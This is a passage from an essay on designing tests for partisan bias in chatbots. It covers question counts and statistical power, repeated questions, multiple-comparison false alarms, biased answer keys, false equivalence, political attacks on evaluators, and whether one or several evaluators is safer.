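Most existing tests are much too small to reliably detect a gap between the two political sides. With 67 questions on one side and 33 on the other, as in the Just Facts test, an evaluator would detect a difference between rates of 8 percent and 12 percent only about one time in ten.

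The test could then run as follows:

1. The evaluator draws 980 settled questions per side under its published rule. Half of them are public and half are hidden.
2. Panels vote on the answers. If they split on 10 percent, 882 questions per side remain for the main score and 98 per side go into the separate one.
3. On a single day, the evaluator asks a named version of the chatbot each question once, in a new conversation.
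4. Software scores the answers against the key, and people check a random sample.
5. The chatbot makes 71 errors on one side (8.0 percent) and 106 on the other (12.0 percent).
6. The evaluator publishes both error rates and the gap of 4.0 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.2 to 6.8 points.

Repeating a smaller set of questions is a poor substitute for asking more questions. If the evaluator asked 88 questions ten times each, it would still have 880 answers per side. But a chatbot that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.5, those 880 answers give only as much information as 880 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 160 independent ones.

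Testing many chatbots raises the risk of false alarms. If seven chatbots have no real gap and the tests are independent, there is a 30 percent chance that at least one will appear to have a gap. To bring the overall risk back to about 5 percent while keeping the same chance of detecting a real gap, the evaluator needs about 1,400 questions per side.

Adding more questions cannot correct a biased answer key. If the key were wrong on 4 percent of one side's questions and none of the other's, a perfectly accurate chatbot would score four points lower on the first side. The evaluator should therefore take as much care with the panels as with the size of the test.

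### Does balance reward false equivalence?

Critics of balanced journalism object that giving two sides equal space can make a weak claim look as good as a strong one. An evaluator with equal quotas might seem to assume that both parties are wrong equally often, or might teach chatbots to say that everyone has a point.

The quotas apply to the questions, not the scores. A chatbot that responds to a settled falsehood by saying both sides have a point gets the question wrong, whichever side the falsehood favors. Equal numbers of questions let the evaluator measure error rates on both sets of questions with similar precision. They are not an estimate of how many falsehoods each party spreads.

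The evaluator should publish the error rate for each side first and the gap between them second, because a headline about the gap alone could mislead. A chatbot that is wrong 30 percent of the time on both sides has no gap, while one with error rates of 2 and 5 percent has a gap of three percentage points but is better for users of both parties.

Equal quotas can also misrepresent how often users encounter errors. In the worked example, the error rates of 8 and 12 percent average to 10 percent. If users asked about the first kind of falsehood four times as often as the second, they would encounter errors 8.8 percent of the time (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 12). An evaluator could show this difference by reporting a separate result for the random sample of real users' questions.

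The objection is strongest for value judgments, where the evaluator does score equal treatment. If a persuasive essay for one policy has to rely on falsehoods and an essay for the opposite policy doesn't, a truthful model can't make them equally persuasive. The evaluator should first check the facts in both essays, then compare only effort, tone and willingness to help. Even then, people will disagree about which requests match, and no formula can settle that disagreement.

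### When political leaders attack the evaluator

A party leader can call any evaluator biased, however fair its procedure. In the experiment with ChatGPT, an accusation like this made the chatbot less persuasive, but it still changed people's minds.

The evaluator can make its verdicts more awkward to attack by getting public commitments early. If a party's own nominees have approved the rule for choosing questions and signed the answers before anyone knows the results, a leader who calls the test rigged has to explain why they took part. But supporters might just see the nominees as traitors. Researchers could test this by showing partisans a verdict and a leader's attack on it, with and without signatures from their own side.

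### One evaluator or several?

A single evaluator would give the public one set of comparable results, but anyone who captured it would control them all. With several evaluators, the public could compare verdicts, and a party that distrusted one could look at another. But each party might adopt the evaluator whose verdicts it liked, and companies could advertise their highest score.

Three evaluators are safer than one if people rely on what most of them find. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of capture, and these chances are independent. The chance that two or more are captured is then only 2.8 percent. But the chance that at least one is captured is 27 percent, which supports Evans and colleagues' worry that more arbiters mean more opportunities for capture. Three evaluators are therefore more dangerous than one if people believe whichever one they like.

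The majority's view would be easier to see if evaluators used the same questions. Three organisations could each write their own answer key for those questions, score the same chatbot answers and publish their results together on a date that no company controls. Readers could then tell whether the organisations disagreed about the facts or had asked different questions. Inconsistent methods already make AI evaluations hard to compare, as Solaiman also pointed out.

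The organisations would need different funders and different panel members. If all three depended on the same levy, a government that controlled it could pressure them all at once, and the 2.8 percent figure would be far too low.
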